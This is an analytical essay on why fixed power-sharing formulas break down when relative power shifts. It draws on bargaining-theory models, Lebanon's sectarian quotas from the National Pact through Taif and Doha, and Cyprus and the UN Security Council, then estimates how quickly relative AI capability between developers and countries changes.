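
This is a special case of a more general condition, which Powell proved for a wide class of games. Let B be the present value of everything that there is to divide, now and in future, and let M₁ and M₂ be what the two parties can secure by force. The symbol δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received in the next period. Peace is impossible if party 1 is rising and

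δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each party gets as much as it could take by force. The left-hand side is how much more the rising party will be able to take next period. When this shift is larger than the surplus, the rising party cannot make a believable offer that the other party would accept.

Whether Coast can buy Hill off depends heavily on how patient the provinces are. In the earlier example of a shift from 0.4 to 0.7, it can do so if both provinces value next year's revenue at only 90 per cent of this year's. A full year's revenue followed by 0.44 a year is then worth an average of 0.496 to Hill, slightly more than the 0.48 it expects from war. Powell also shows that the condition never holds if nothing changes from one period to the next, so a static balance of power gives neither side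 a preventive motive, however unequal it is.

### What a fixed formula adds

An outdated share gives the rising party a reason to attack after the balance has moved, while a preventive motive leads the declining party to attack before it moves. Revising the share removes the rising party's reason to attack, but the declining party fears that revision. A formula can also become outdated after a smaller shift. The rising party would rather fight than keep an equal split between once-equal parties after p has moved by 0.125, whereas the preventive motive, when shares are revisable, requires a foreseen shift of 0.25.

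What fixing the share does to these dangers depends on whether anyone can enforce it. Take an equal split, d = 0.2 and patient provinces, and let Coast's chance of winning be about to rise from 0.5 to 0.65. Hill can get 0.40 a year by fighting now. The payoffs in Powell's model then give these results:

| Rule for the share | What happens after the shift | Hill's yearly return from waiting | Outcome |
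|---|---|---|---|
| Open to revision | Coast gets at least 0.52 | Up to 0.48 | Hill waits, and there is no war |
| Fixed and enforced | Coast stays at 0.50 | 0.50 | Hill waits, and Coast is dissatisfied |
| Fixed, but Coast can overturn it by force | Coast fights | 0.28 | Hill attacks first |

A binding formula removes Hill's preventive motive, but it gives Coast 0.02 less than Coast would get by force, so only enforcement keeps Coast from using force.

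The last row is the worst of the three. A shift of 0.15 is well below the 0.25 that would lead to war if the provinces could revise the shares, but Hill now expects a later war in which it will be weaker, so it prefers to fight today. This assumes that the rules or domestic politics prevent a last-minute concession. If they do, a rigid formula without an enforcer is more dangerous than no fixed formula.

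Enforcement usually means changing p or d. An outside guarantor who promised to fight whoever started a war would lower the attacker's chance of winning. If the guarantor's involvement also raised d to 0.3, Coast would tolerate the equal split until its chance of winning passed 0.714.

Keeping up such a deterrent costs money, and Powell shows that this cost can become a reason for war even without a shift in power. For patient states, at least one side prefers fighting if war would destroy a smaller fraction than both sides together must spend each year on deterring each other. He cites a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower wondered whether the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

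### Concessions that make the other side stronger

So far, Coast's growth has come from outside the bargain. But sometimes what the parties are dividing is itself a source of strength, as Czechoslovakia was at Munich in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A share of compute would be similar, since its holder can use it to develop more capable systems. Each concession then weakens the party that makes it and invites another demand, so one might expect the declining party to fight before making any.

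*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1997) found, as Powell reports, that the parties in this situation never fight as long as small concessions lead only to small changes in power. Each time, the rising party asks for the most that the declining party will give up without a war, so the declining party ends up with less and less. The declining party still has no reason to attack, because accepting always leaves it exactly as well off as fighting would. The rising party has no reason to attack either, because it gets everything saved by avoiding war.

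The peace depends on the steps being small. If one concession includes a mountain pass or a river crossing, the rising party's chance of winning may jump, and the declining party may fight to avoid giving it up. Powell finds that how large a jump must be to start a war depends on who makes the offers. If the rising party dictates them, it already takes all the savings from peace, so even a small jump can start a war. If the declining party makes them, it keeps those savings, so only a jump of at least d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the example, can do so. A fixed formula rules out small steps by design. When it changes, it tends to change all at once, and Fearon's result does not cover that case.

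### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares one period with the next. He has doubted that economic growth ever shifts military power fast enough to meet it, though he admits that plausible values for such simple models are extremely hard to find. If he is right, the preventive motive should pose little threat to most fixed formulas. Krainin (2015) disagrees, deriving a different sufficient condition under which even a fairly slow shift can cause preventive war if it continues for long enough.

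With the same payoffs, a slow shift can still lead to war if it lasts long enough. Suppose Coast's chance of winning climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 over ten years, or four percentage points a year, so that no single step comes near 0.25. The best peaceful deal Hill could get is the entire revenue for all ten years, followed by the 0.36 a year that Coast will leave it. If Hill values each year at 99 per cent of the one before, that deal is worth an average of about 0.42 a year. Fighting now is worth 0.48, so war follows even on such generous terms. If Hill values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, the same deal is worth up to 0.62 and peace is possible again. The danger of slow shifts therefore depends largely on how far ahead leaders look, which nobody has a good way of measuring.

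Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. This makes sense if the decline is gentle at first and steep later, because Hill can enjoy several good years and still attack from nearly the same position just before the steep part begins. A decade of calm therefore doesn't prove that the parties to a fixed formula are past the danger.

### Bargaining over power itself

A rising party that cannot credibly promise to behave well later might instead make itself weaker now. If Coast hands over the ships it would have used to break its word, the other side does not need to trust it. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) presents a two-period model in which each offer divides military resources as well as territory. As a result, war never occurs in equilibrium, no matter how large or fast the coming shift is.

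Chadefaux gives many examples. In the eighteenth century Choiseul, the French foreign minister, kept the navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany placed their coal and steel, which they would have needed for another war, under a joint authority. This let Germany's economy grow while making it hard to turn the growth into arms without France noticing. The authority could fine members that broke the rules, but it had no force of its own.

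Chadefaux's theorem is persuasive only where the parties can actually trade their sources of power. Training, morale and knowledge are hard to give away. Other assets, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so a party may be able to concede only too little or too much. Chadefaux thinks intangible assets are a smaller problem than they seem, because they mostly multiply the effect of material ones, and a party can compensate by giving up more material assets.

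A deeper difficulty is that wealth brings both comfort and power. Fearon suggests that China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. He finds that when the same resource supplies both, his peaceful result depends on the two sides being equally patient. If they value the future differently, war becomes possible again, because the declining party wants a large concession now to protect its later position, and a rising party that cares mainly about the present will not make it.

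### How fighting ends the problem

In Powell's model, a war is a lottery that one side wins outright. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars don't end that way. Of the 104 interstate wars they count between 1816 and 1991, 67 ended while both sides could still have fought on. If the commitment problem caused those wars and both parties survived, the problem should have remained, and it is not obvious why the fighting stopped.

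In the model, a war is a series of battles, and the sides can negotiate before each one. Every battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one of them to collapse. If only one side attacks, the other bears all the risk of collapse. Threatening a long war could deter a surprise attack, but neither side believes the threat because both would rather settle quickly. The prospect of a short war with small losses therefore tempts them to attack. As the fighting destroys more of the prize, there is less to gain from continuing, and threats that neither side believed at the start become believable. Peace becomes possible only at certain points in the war, and by the time it comes, both sides can be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the beginning.

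In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, the shift in power comes from the advantage of surprise, and they argue that the same lesson applies to shifts caused by growth. That is plausible, but growth continues after the fighting ends. If a settlement lasts because the sides are exhausted, their recovery could undo it, as happened with the majorities that Horowitz describes.

### Evidence from actual conflicts

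The theory is hard to test because it concerns what leaders expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that a statistical test needs a measure of how leaders think power will change, but records of troops or economic output show only the power that states already have. Selection is another difficulty. Chadefaux notes that pre-emptive wars almost never happen, which could mean that the mechanism is unimportant or that states foresee the danger and negotiate to remove it. He prefers the second explanation, though the number of wars alone is consistent with both.

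The length of civil wars gives some support to the commitment problem as an explanation. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. After years of fighting, each side should have a fairly accurate idea of the other's strength, so misjudgement is a poor explanation for why they keep fighting. This weakens misjudgement, the main rival theory, more than it confirms the commitment problem, since long wars could have other causes, such as leaders who profit from them.

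Powell's main historical case is the outbreak of war in 1939. Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and decided to fight as it became more certain, the opposite of what we would expect if better information led to peace. At a conference in November 1937, Hitler said that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he would settle the territorial question by then at the latest. The state that expected to decline was therefore an aggressor, not a threatened defender of the existing order. Powell concedes that his claim that war would have come even with full information on both sides is a judgement about a counterfactual.

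Powell thinks the most direct evidence for his mechanism comes from legislatures, where an election can transfer power overnight. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo argued that a party that rarely wins office has the strongest reason to lock in its policies when it does, even if that makes them less effective. He tested this on the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a state budget. Fiscal conservatives who expected to lose control of their state's legislature were significantly more likely to propose the veto than those who expected to keep control.

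## How far the outdated quotas caused the civil war, and what replaced them

Accounts that blame Lebanon's quotas for the war of 1975 to 1990 usually describe the same sequence of events. Muslim leaders demanded an equal share of power, and Maronite leaders refused because they feared that a small concession would lead to larger ones. Some of the disappointed parties then joined forces with the armed Palestinian groups in the country, and in April 1975 Christian militias went to war with the Palestinians and their allies. The evidence for most of these steps is good, but it is less certain that each caused the next.

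### From demands for parity to war

Makdisi and Sadaka (2005), in *The Lebanese Civil War, 1975–90*, report constant calls from Muslim leaders for a more equal division of power. A larger share would also have brought Muslims more public jobs and a better chance of entering private business, which Christians largely controlled. The Maronite leadership tended to ignore these calls. Makdisi and Sadaka think it feared the political consequences of losing even a little constitutional power, which is a reasonable inference, but they give no direct evidence for it.

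President Fouad Chehab, who governed from 1958 to 1964, did introduce an equal split of public-sector posts between Christians and Muslims and promote development in the poor south, according to *Re-visioning 'Lebanon'* (Athanasiadis, 2016). But the ratio of Christians to Muslims in parliament stayed at six to five.

Schulhofer-Wohl, in *The Lebanese Civil War, 1975-1990*, argues that because there was no procedure for revising the shares, a dissatisfied party could only accept its share or threaten the whole pact. Threats had worked before, as in 1948, when the Shia first got the speaker's chair after their politicians threatened violence in the streets. When President Chamoun tried to extend his time in office in 1958, the Druze leader Kamal Jumblatt took the dispute out of parliament, and his followers fought in the mountains.

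The alliance with the Palestinians is also well documented. Makdisi and Sadaka write that some Lebanese groups saw it as a way to press the Maronites into accepting reform. Traditional Muslim politicians wanted a larger share within the sectarian system, while the Lebanese National Movement, a coalition of mostly left-wing and Arab nationalist parties led by Jumblatt, wanted to abolish sectarian shares.

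The war began on 13 April 1975 in Ain al-Rammaneh, a suburb of Beirut where the leader of the Phalange was due to attend the dedication of a church. A car tried to break through a checkpoint, and four people died in the gun battle that followed, two of them Phalange members. That afternoon a bus carrying 30 members of Palestinian organisations, some of them armed, drove through the suburb, and 27 of them were shot dead. The first clash was between a Maronite party and the Palestinians and had no direct connection with seats in parliament, which is the weakest point in the case against the quotas. The alliance joined the dispute over power-sharing to the dispute over Palestinian arms, but the dispute over power-sharing might not have led to war on its own.

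### Palestinian arms, foreign armies and inequality

Armed Palestinian groups became much stronger in Lebanon after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The Lebanese army fought them in 1968 and 1969, until Egypt mediated a settlement that left them some freedom to attack Israel from Lebanese soil. When Jordan expelled the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1970, southern Lebanon became its only base for such attacks, and Israel's reprisals hit the people who lived there. In 1973 the army entered the refugee camps to bring them under state control. Schulhofer-Wohl reports that the Syrian president, Hafez al-Asad, warned the Lebanese president, Suleiman Frangieh, not to continue. The conflict over these groups fits the date of the war much better than population change, which had been going on for decades.

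Syrian and Israeli intervention explains the war's length better than its outbreak. Syria sent troops in April 1976, a year after the fighting began, to stop the PLO and its Lebanese allies from winning, and later changed sides. Israel invaded in 1978 and again in 1982. Makdisi and Sadaka cite research in which civil wars lasted nine years on average with outside intervention and a year and a half without it. Some of that difference may be because outsiders have more time to join long wars. Money also helps explain the war's length. By one estimate the militias raised about $15 billion inside Lebanon and received twice as much from abroad.

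A third explanation is inequality. Athanasiadis gives an annual income per person of $803 in Beirut and $151 in the south, where many Shia lived. By the 1970s large numbers of Shia had moved to the poor suburbs around the capital. However, the economy had grown by about 7 per cent a year since 1950, and the poor were a smaller share of the population than in the early 1950s. Class also did not match religion closely. The political scientist Theodor Hanf, whom Athanasiadis cites, found that 45 per cent of industrial workers were Christian and 55 per cent Muslim. Once the war started, poor people fought on both sides. Inequality helps to explain why Musa al-Sadr found so many followers among the Shia, but not why the front lines ran between religious communities.

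Historians' explanations of the civil war often follow their own loyalties. Ghanem (2019), in *The 1975 Lebanese Civil War(s)*, finds that accounts associated with the Maronites stress Palestinian arms, while those associated with Muslims stress Maronite control of the state. Left-leaning writers describe the war as a failed social revolution. After the amnesty of 1991, many Lebanese preferred to call the conflict a war that others had fought on their soil. Ghanem places el-Khazen, whose account of the National Pact is the standard one, among the writers who emphasise outside causes.

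### A statistical test

The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler's model estimates the probability that a civil war will start in a country within five years. It uses income, economic growth, raw-material exports, population size, the time since the last war and several measures of social division. Makdisi and Sadaka applied it to Lebanon. For 1970 it gave a probability of 2.6 per cent, less than half the average of about 6 per cent for all the countries in the data. A version that uses secondary school enrolment instead of income gave 0.72 per cent. The estimates were low because Lebanon's economy was growing, it exported few raw materials and its small population was nearly all Arabic-speaking.

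The model gives a country a higher risk of civil war if its largest ethnic group makes up between 45 and 90 per cent of the population. Lebanon did not meet this condition, but Makdisi and Sadaka suggest that religious divisions there worked as language divisions do elsewhere. If the larger religious community counts as the dominant group, they argue, the model comes closer to explaining the causes of the war. The improvement is small, because their coefficient for dominance raises the odds of war by about 60 per cent. That would take the estimated risk from 2.6 per cent to just over 4, still below the average.

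Makdisi and Sadaka conclude that the war's main causes were political, not economic. That is probably right, but the test supports it only weakly. Events with a probability of 2.6 per cent do happen, and one country cannot refute a model of many countries. The model also has no variable for foreign armed groups or for the gap between a community's share of seats and its share of the population, so we cannot use its poor performance to judge which of the two mattered more.

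### Picard's objection and the offer of 1976

In *Is the Consociational system reformable?*, Picard doubts that a better ratio would have solved the problem. In a majority democracy, a group that gains enough seats can govern. Lebanon's leaders governed by consensus and its minorities had a veto, so extra Muslim deputies would have changed less than they would have under majority rule. After the war, Christians held half the seats but still had no veto of their own, because so many of their deputies depended on Muslim votes and on a few powerful leaders.

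Picard's best evidence comes from 1976, when Frangieh proposed constitutional changes that would have given Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, and Jumblatt's movement rejected them. Picard infers that the dispute was about whether to have sectarian representation at all. She points out that the 1989 settlement differed little from Frangieh's proposals, although about 120,000 people had died in the meantime. The balance of power in Lebanon and the region, however, had changed.

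Bargaining theory suggests another reason for the refusal. A side that expects to win has little reason to accept half, and in early 1976 Jumblatt's movement and the Palestinians were gaining ground, which is why Syria sent troops against them that April. The same offer ten years earlier, before the PLO arrived in strength, might well have satisfied the traditional Muslim politicians, who only wanted a larger share. Picard shows that parity could not stop the war once it had begun, but leaves open whether it could have prevented it.

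She also rejects the opposite view, that the system worked well until outsiders wrecked it. According to Lijphart, outside threats should unite the communities of a divided country, as French rule did in 1943, so the split among the Lebanese over the Palestinian question needs explaining. Lijphart himself answers that outside intervention set off the war in a system already weakened by its rigidity.

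### A rising party's grievance or a preventive motive

Powell's model helps to separate the two possible motives. In 1975 Muslims held 45.5 per cent of the seats and were roughly 55 to 64 per cent of the population. If each community's chance of winning equalled its share of the population, a war would have been worthwhile for Muslims only if it destroyed less than about 17 per cent of the total, using the lower population figure, or 29 per cent, using the higher. The actual war did far more damage. Makdisi and Sadaka cite estimates of 144,000 deaths and $80 billion to $160 billion in lost production at 1995 prices, roughly a decade of prewar output. Leaders who expected a short war could still have thought the likely losses acceptable.

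But population is a poor measure of military strength, and it changed too slowly to explain when the war began. The Muslim share was rising by only about a third of a percentage point a year. The Palestinians changed the balance much faster. Makdisi and Sadaka report 8,000 to 10,000 fighters in the main Christian militia and about the same number in the main Druze and Shia militias combined, though their figures come from different years of the war. The Palestinians added close to 8,000. If the number of fighters alone decided the war, they would have raised their side's chance of winning from about 50 to about 65 per cent. That side held 45.5 per cent of the seats, so if war would destroy a fifth of what the sides were dividing, the tolerable range ends at a 57 per cent chance of winning. The calculation leaves out the army and the smaller militias, so it is only a rough estimate of the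 change.

A rising party's grievance explains why the Palestinians found Lebanese allies. The Christian militias seem to have acted more from a preventive motive, though their most immediate fear was Palestinian arms, not the Muslim birth rate. Schulhofer-Wohl reports that sympathetic army officers helped train the militias, in some cases years before the war. After 1973 the militias had good reason to think that the state would never disarm the Palestinians and that their own position would worsen if they waited. But the training could also have been for self-defence, and the events of 13 April look more like retaliation that escalated than a planned attack.

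The outdated quotas therefore helped cause the war, but probably would not have caused it alone. They gave Muslim and left-wing parties a reason to want the Palestinians' help, and they left no peaceful way to settle the dispute. Without the Palestinian forces, Lebanon would more likely have had another short crisis like that of 1958 than fifteen years of war.

### The Taif Agreement

Lebanon's members of parliament negotiated a settlement in Taif, Saudi Arabia, in October 1989. The army commander, Michel Aoun, who headed one of two rival governments, refused to recognise it, and Syrian and Lebanese forces drove him out a year later. By then Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and Makdisi and Sadaka think this gave Arab and Western governments a reason to help end the Lebanese war before they turned to Iraq.

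The agreement kept the principle of sectarian shares but changed their size and the powers that went with them:

| | Before the war | After Taif |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in parliament | Six Christian to five Muslim | Equal |
| Choice of prime minister | The president appointed him after consulting leading politicians | The president must follow the wishes of parliament |
| Executive power | Mainly the president | The cabinet as a whole, half Christian and half Muslim |
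| Speaker's term | One year | Four years |
| How long the shares last | "Temporary", with no end date | Until parliament abolishes them, with no date |

The changes to the offices may have mattered more than the changes to the seats. Only one person can be president, so the negotiators left the presidency with the Maronites and moved much of its power to the cabinet, which they could divide. The cabinet decides by consensus or, if that fails, by majority vote, but fundamental questions need a two-thirds majority.

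The new ratio did little to reduce the mismatch. If the population kept changing at its long-run rate, the Christian share of the population fell by four or five percentage points between 1975 and 1989, and Taif cut the Christian share of seats by four and a half. This left Christians overrepresented by 10 to 18 points, about as much as when the war began.

Taif also repeated the original fault of a temporary rule with no end date. According to Libnanews' *Taif Agreement* (2026), Article 95 of the constitution calls for a national body under the president to draw up a staged plan to end sectarian quotas, and Article 22 promises a Senate for the religious communities once voters elect the first parliament without quotas. Until then, Article 24 keeps the equal split. Salvatore, in *State, Constitution and Democracy in Divided Societies*, calls this a paradox, because the constitution aims to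 abolish sectarian shares while giving instructions for applying them. If nobody acts, the shares stay as they are, so the communities that benefit from them have no reason to hurry.

The promise is also harder to accept than a new ratio, because the declining communities would have to give up their guarantee altogether. Picard explains that many Lebanese resist because, if religious law still governed marriage and other family matters, abolishing the quotas could let the largest community impose its views on the rest, and many fear that the Shia would do so. She thinks ending the quotas would make the country more democratic only if a secular citizenship came with it. The Senate would partly protect the communities, but only on fundamental issues.

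The old six-to-five ratio rested on a claim about numbers that a census could have disproved. Taif's even split has the advantage of expressing a partnership between two communities, which a new population figure does not refute so directly. Makdisi and Sadaka concluded in 2005 that the demands for fairer sharing had been met, and thought a new civil war unlikely without outside interference.

Syria also enforced the Taif agreement, which allowed Syrian troops to stay for a time to help restore order. They stayed until April 2005. Syria settled disputes that the president, prime minister and speaker could not, and kept quarrels from escalating. But its role had serious drawbacks. Picard lists several "exceptional" changes to the rules in the 1990s, including an extension of the president's term, and Bahout writes that Syria managed the tension between Sunnis and Shia while also making it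 worse. A guarantor can keep a fixed formula in place, but it may also use its position to run the country.

### The Doha Agreement and the position in late 2026

The first serious test came in May 2008, three years after the Syrians left, when a long political deadlock led to fighting between mostly Shia militias and Sunni and Druze groups. Qatar brokered the Doha Agreement, which ended the fighting and provided for a new president and a national unity government. Hezbollah, the strongest Shia party, and its allies received 11 of the 30 cabinet posts, just over a third, which let them block any decision that needed two thirds.

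The Doha Agreement shifted power without changing the even split between Christians and Muslims, by giving a veto to a political alliance that included both Shia and Christians. The system was therefore somewhat more flexible than the fixed ratio suggests. But the alliance got its veto only after an armed clash, much as the Shia had got the post of speaker after a threat of violence sixty years earlier.

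The quotas are still in force in late 2026. Maronites have 34 of the 128 seats in parliament, and Sunnis and Shia have 27 each. Shia hold 21 per cent of the seats, although they were 29 per cent of voters in 2016. Maronites hold 27 per cent of the seats but were 21 per cent of voters that year. The imbalance in representation is now as much between Shia and Maronites as between Muslims and Christians generally.

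Armed strength has not followed these numbers. Arab Center Washington DC's *Legacies of Lebanon’s 1975-1990 Civil War* describes how Israel's assault in 2023 and 2024 weakened Hezbollah, which had been the country's most influential political force. The Shia share of the population did not fall as a result. A formula based on power would therefore have had to reduce Shia representation, while one based on population would not.

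Hezbollah entered Iran's war with Israel and the United States on 2 March 2026, and a week later parliament postponed the next election and extended its own term by two years. Naharnet's *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years* (2026) reports a vote of 76 to 41, with four abstentions. Hezbollah voted in favour, while the main Christian parties voted against, arguing that the war justified a delay but not necessarily one of two years. The Constitutional Council rejected all appeals in April, according to International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026), so the present deputies will remain until May 2028.

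Prime Minister Nawaf Salam has called for the full implementation of Taif, as did the senior Shia cleric Ahmad Kabalan on 27 November 2026, but they stressed different parts of it. Salam spoke about the state's sole right to decide on war and peace, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lebanese PM says state must control war, peace for full sovereignty*, while Kabalan asked for a parliament without sectarian quotas. Thirty-seven years after the agreement, Lebanon has set no date for either that parliament or the Senate.

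### Cyprus and the Security Council

Lebanon's formula lasted 32 years before the war, but Cyprus shows that a fixed formula can fail much sooner, even without a large change in population. Its 1960 constitution gave Greek Cypriots 70 per cent of the ministries, parliamentary seats and civil service posts, and Turkish Cypriots 30 per cent. Turkish Cypriots made up about 18 per cent of the population, so their quota exceeded their population share by 12 points from the start.

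The Turkish Cypriot vice-president could veto decisions on foreign affairs and defence, and tax laws needed a separate majority among each community's deputies. In November 1963 President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the main vetoes and brought the shares into line with population. The Turkish side rejected them, fighting broke out in December, and Turkish Cypriots soon stopped taking part in the government. Greek Cypriots had resented the terms from the start and believed they could do without them. Regular updating of the shares would not have helped, because the two communities disagreed about whether shares should follow population.

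The United Nations Security Council is the opposite case. Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States gave themselves permanent seats in 1945, each with a veto. Since then Britain and France have lost their empires, and Germany, Japan and India have become major powers without a permanent seat. The Charter requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment, so each can block any change that would remove it. In 1965 the Council grew from 11 members to 15, but all the new seats were temporary.

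The rule on amendments explains why the seats have not changed, but not why the excluded states put up with it. One reason is that all five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so a war to take a seat from one of them would destroy far more than the seat is worth. A permanent seat also matters less to a rising state than the presidency did to Lebanon's communities. Japan and Germany grew rich without one, and a state that wants more influence can build up its army or make alliances outside the Council. China, the power that has risen most since 1945, already had a seat, although the government in Beijing took it over from the one in Taipei only in 1971.

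## How fast relative AI capability changes

A fixed split goes out of date when the parties' relative position changes. If they all progress at the same rate, it doesn't. Suppose two developers divide a computing cluster equally, and the length of task that each one's systems can handle doubles every six months. After three years both can handle tasks 64 times as long, but neither has gained on the other.

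Most measurements of relative position in AI take the form of a capability lag, the number of months by which one developer, country or class of models trails another. To turn a lag into a ratio we also need the absolute rate of progress, on a measure that can double, such as task length. If capability doubles every T months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

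2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every seven months, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.8 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the same lead makes the leader 2.8 times as capable. The leader's advantage therefore grows when the whole field speeds up, even if the lag stays the same. The lag can also change. If capability doubles every four months, a lag that grows from four months to eight doubles the leader's advantage. In Lebanon, the ratio between the communities took about half a century to double.

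### Changes of leader

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

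Epoch counts models, not companies, so a new leading model doesn't always mean a new leading company. OpenAI's o1 overtook OpenAI's o1-mini in December 2024, and the two models led for a combined total of more than six months. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

The margins are also tiny. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch periodically recalculates all the scores, and its later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. Each of these scores has an uncertainty range about 11 points wide. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

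The seven-week figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a formula would go out of date. In Powell's model, a party has a preventive motive when it expects its decline to last, but a developer that loses first place in March can reasonably hope to regain it by June. If the lead keeps passing among developers of nearly equal capability, a formula that gives them equal shares could stay roughly right for years. A steady drift in one direction, as in Lebanon, is more dangerous even if it is much slower.

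### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and sells access to it. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters for any agreement that includes countries without a leading developer, because those countries can use the best open-weight model even if they can build little themselves.

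In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading models by an average of three months since 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months and 8 points. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its score is still lower. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the earlier leading model, the lag for 2026 is six months.

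Other tests give a similar range. yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture-assembly photographs. Epoch also warns that its general estimate of the lag may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private.

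The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

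AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. It gives less weight to the network attacks because it has fewer of them, and it says the results do not extend to other capabilities. It also does not know whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

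An estimate for a newer model suggests they hadn't done so by August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. He uses a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity, so his figure could differ from AISI's because the tests differ, not because the lag has changed.

### The United States and China

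Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the countries should resemble the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The shortest gap was four months. The longest was 14 months, from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

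The seven-month gap is more than twice Epoch's three-month estimate for open-weight models over nearly the same years. Some of the difference may come from open-weight models developed outside China, but the method probably matters more. For the comparison between countries, Epoch required scores within one point of each other, which is much stricter than a test of whether one model is significantly better.

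Published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI swung widely in 2026. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the gap as closed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the leading American models. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

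The two most recent assessments differ even more. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 5 October that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind the best American ones, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Less than eight weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28 per cent below the best American model's 65.

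The 3 per cent comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. There isn't much room for a gap between two models that both get most questions right. The Artificial Analysis index leaves more room, but the firm had changed its method a few weeks earlier in a way that slightly lowered Chinese scores, and Anthropic had released a stronger model. Neither percentage converts directly into months.

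Tom's Hardware takes Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and expects the lag to grow to as much as nine. Its reasons are that the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and that American developers have become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Both reasons are plausible, but the article also treats Barry's figure of six to seven months as a measure of general intelligence, when he measured only hacking.

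| Comparison | Source | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general | Epoch AI | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight behind closed, general | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | AISI | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | AISI | April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
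| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | Barry | August 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| China behind the US, general | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the US, general | CAISI | April 2026 | 8 |
| China behind the US, general | Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | 3 to 6, perhaps rising to 9 |

The estimates for 2026 differ from one another by about as much as any of them has changed since 2023, so they don't show a clear trend. Of the two institutes that published a follow-up estimate, Epoch found that the general lag had grown by a month, while AISI found that the lag on hacking had shrunk by two or three months. Parties that wanted to base their shares on a capability lag would first have to agree on a test, much as the Lebanese would have had to agree on who counted as Lebanese.

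### Absolute rates and compute

The best score on the ECI rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is about 16 points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap takes six months to close, which matches Epoch's stricter figure for open-weight models.

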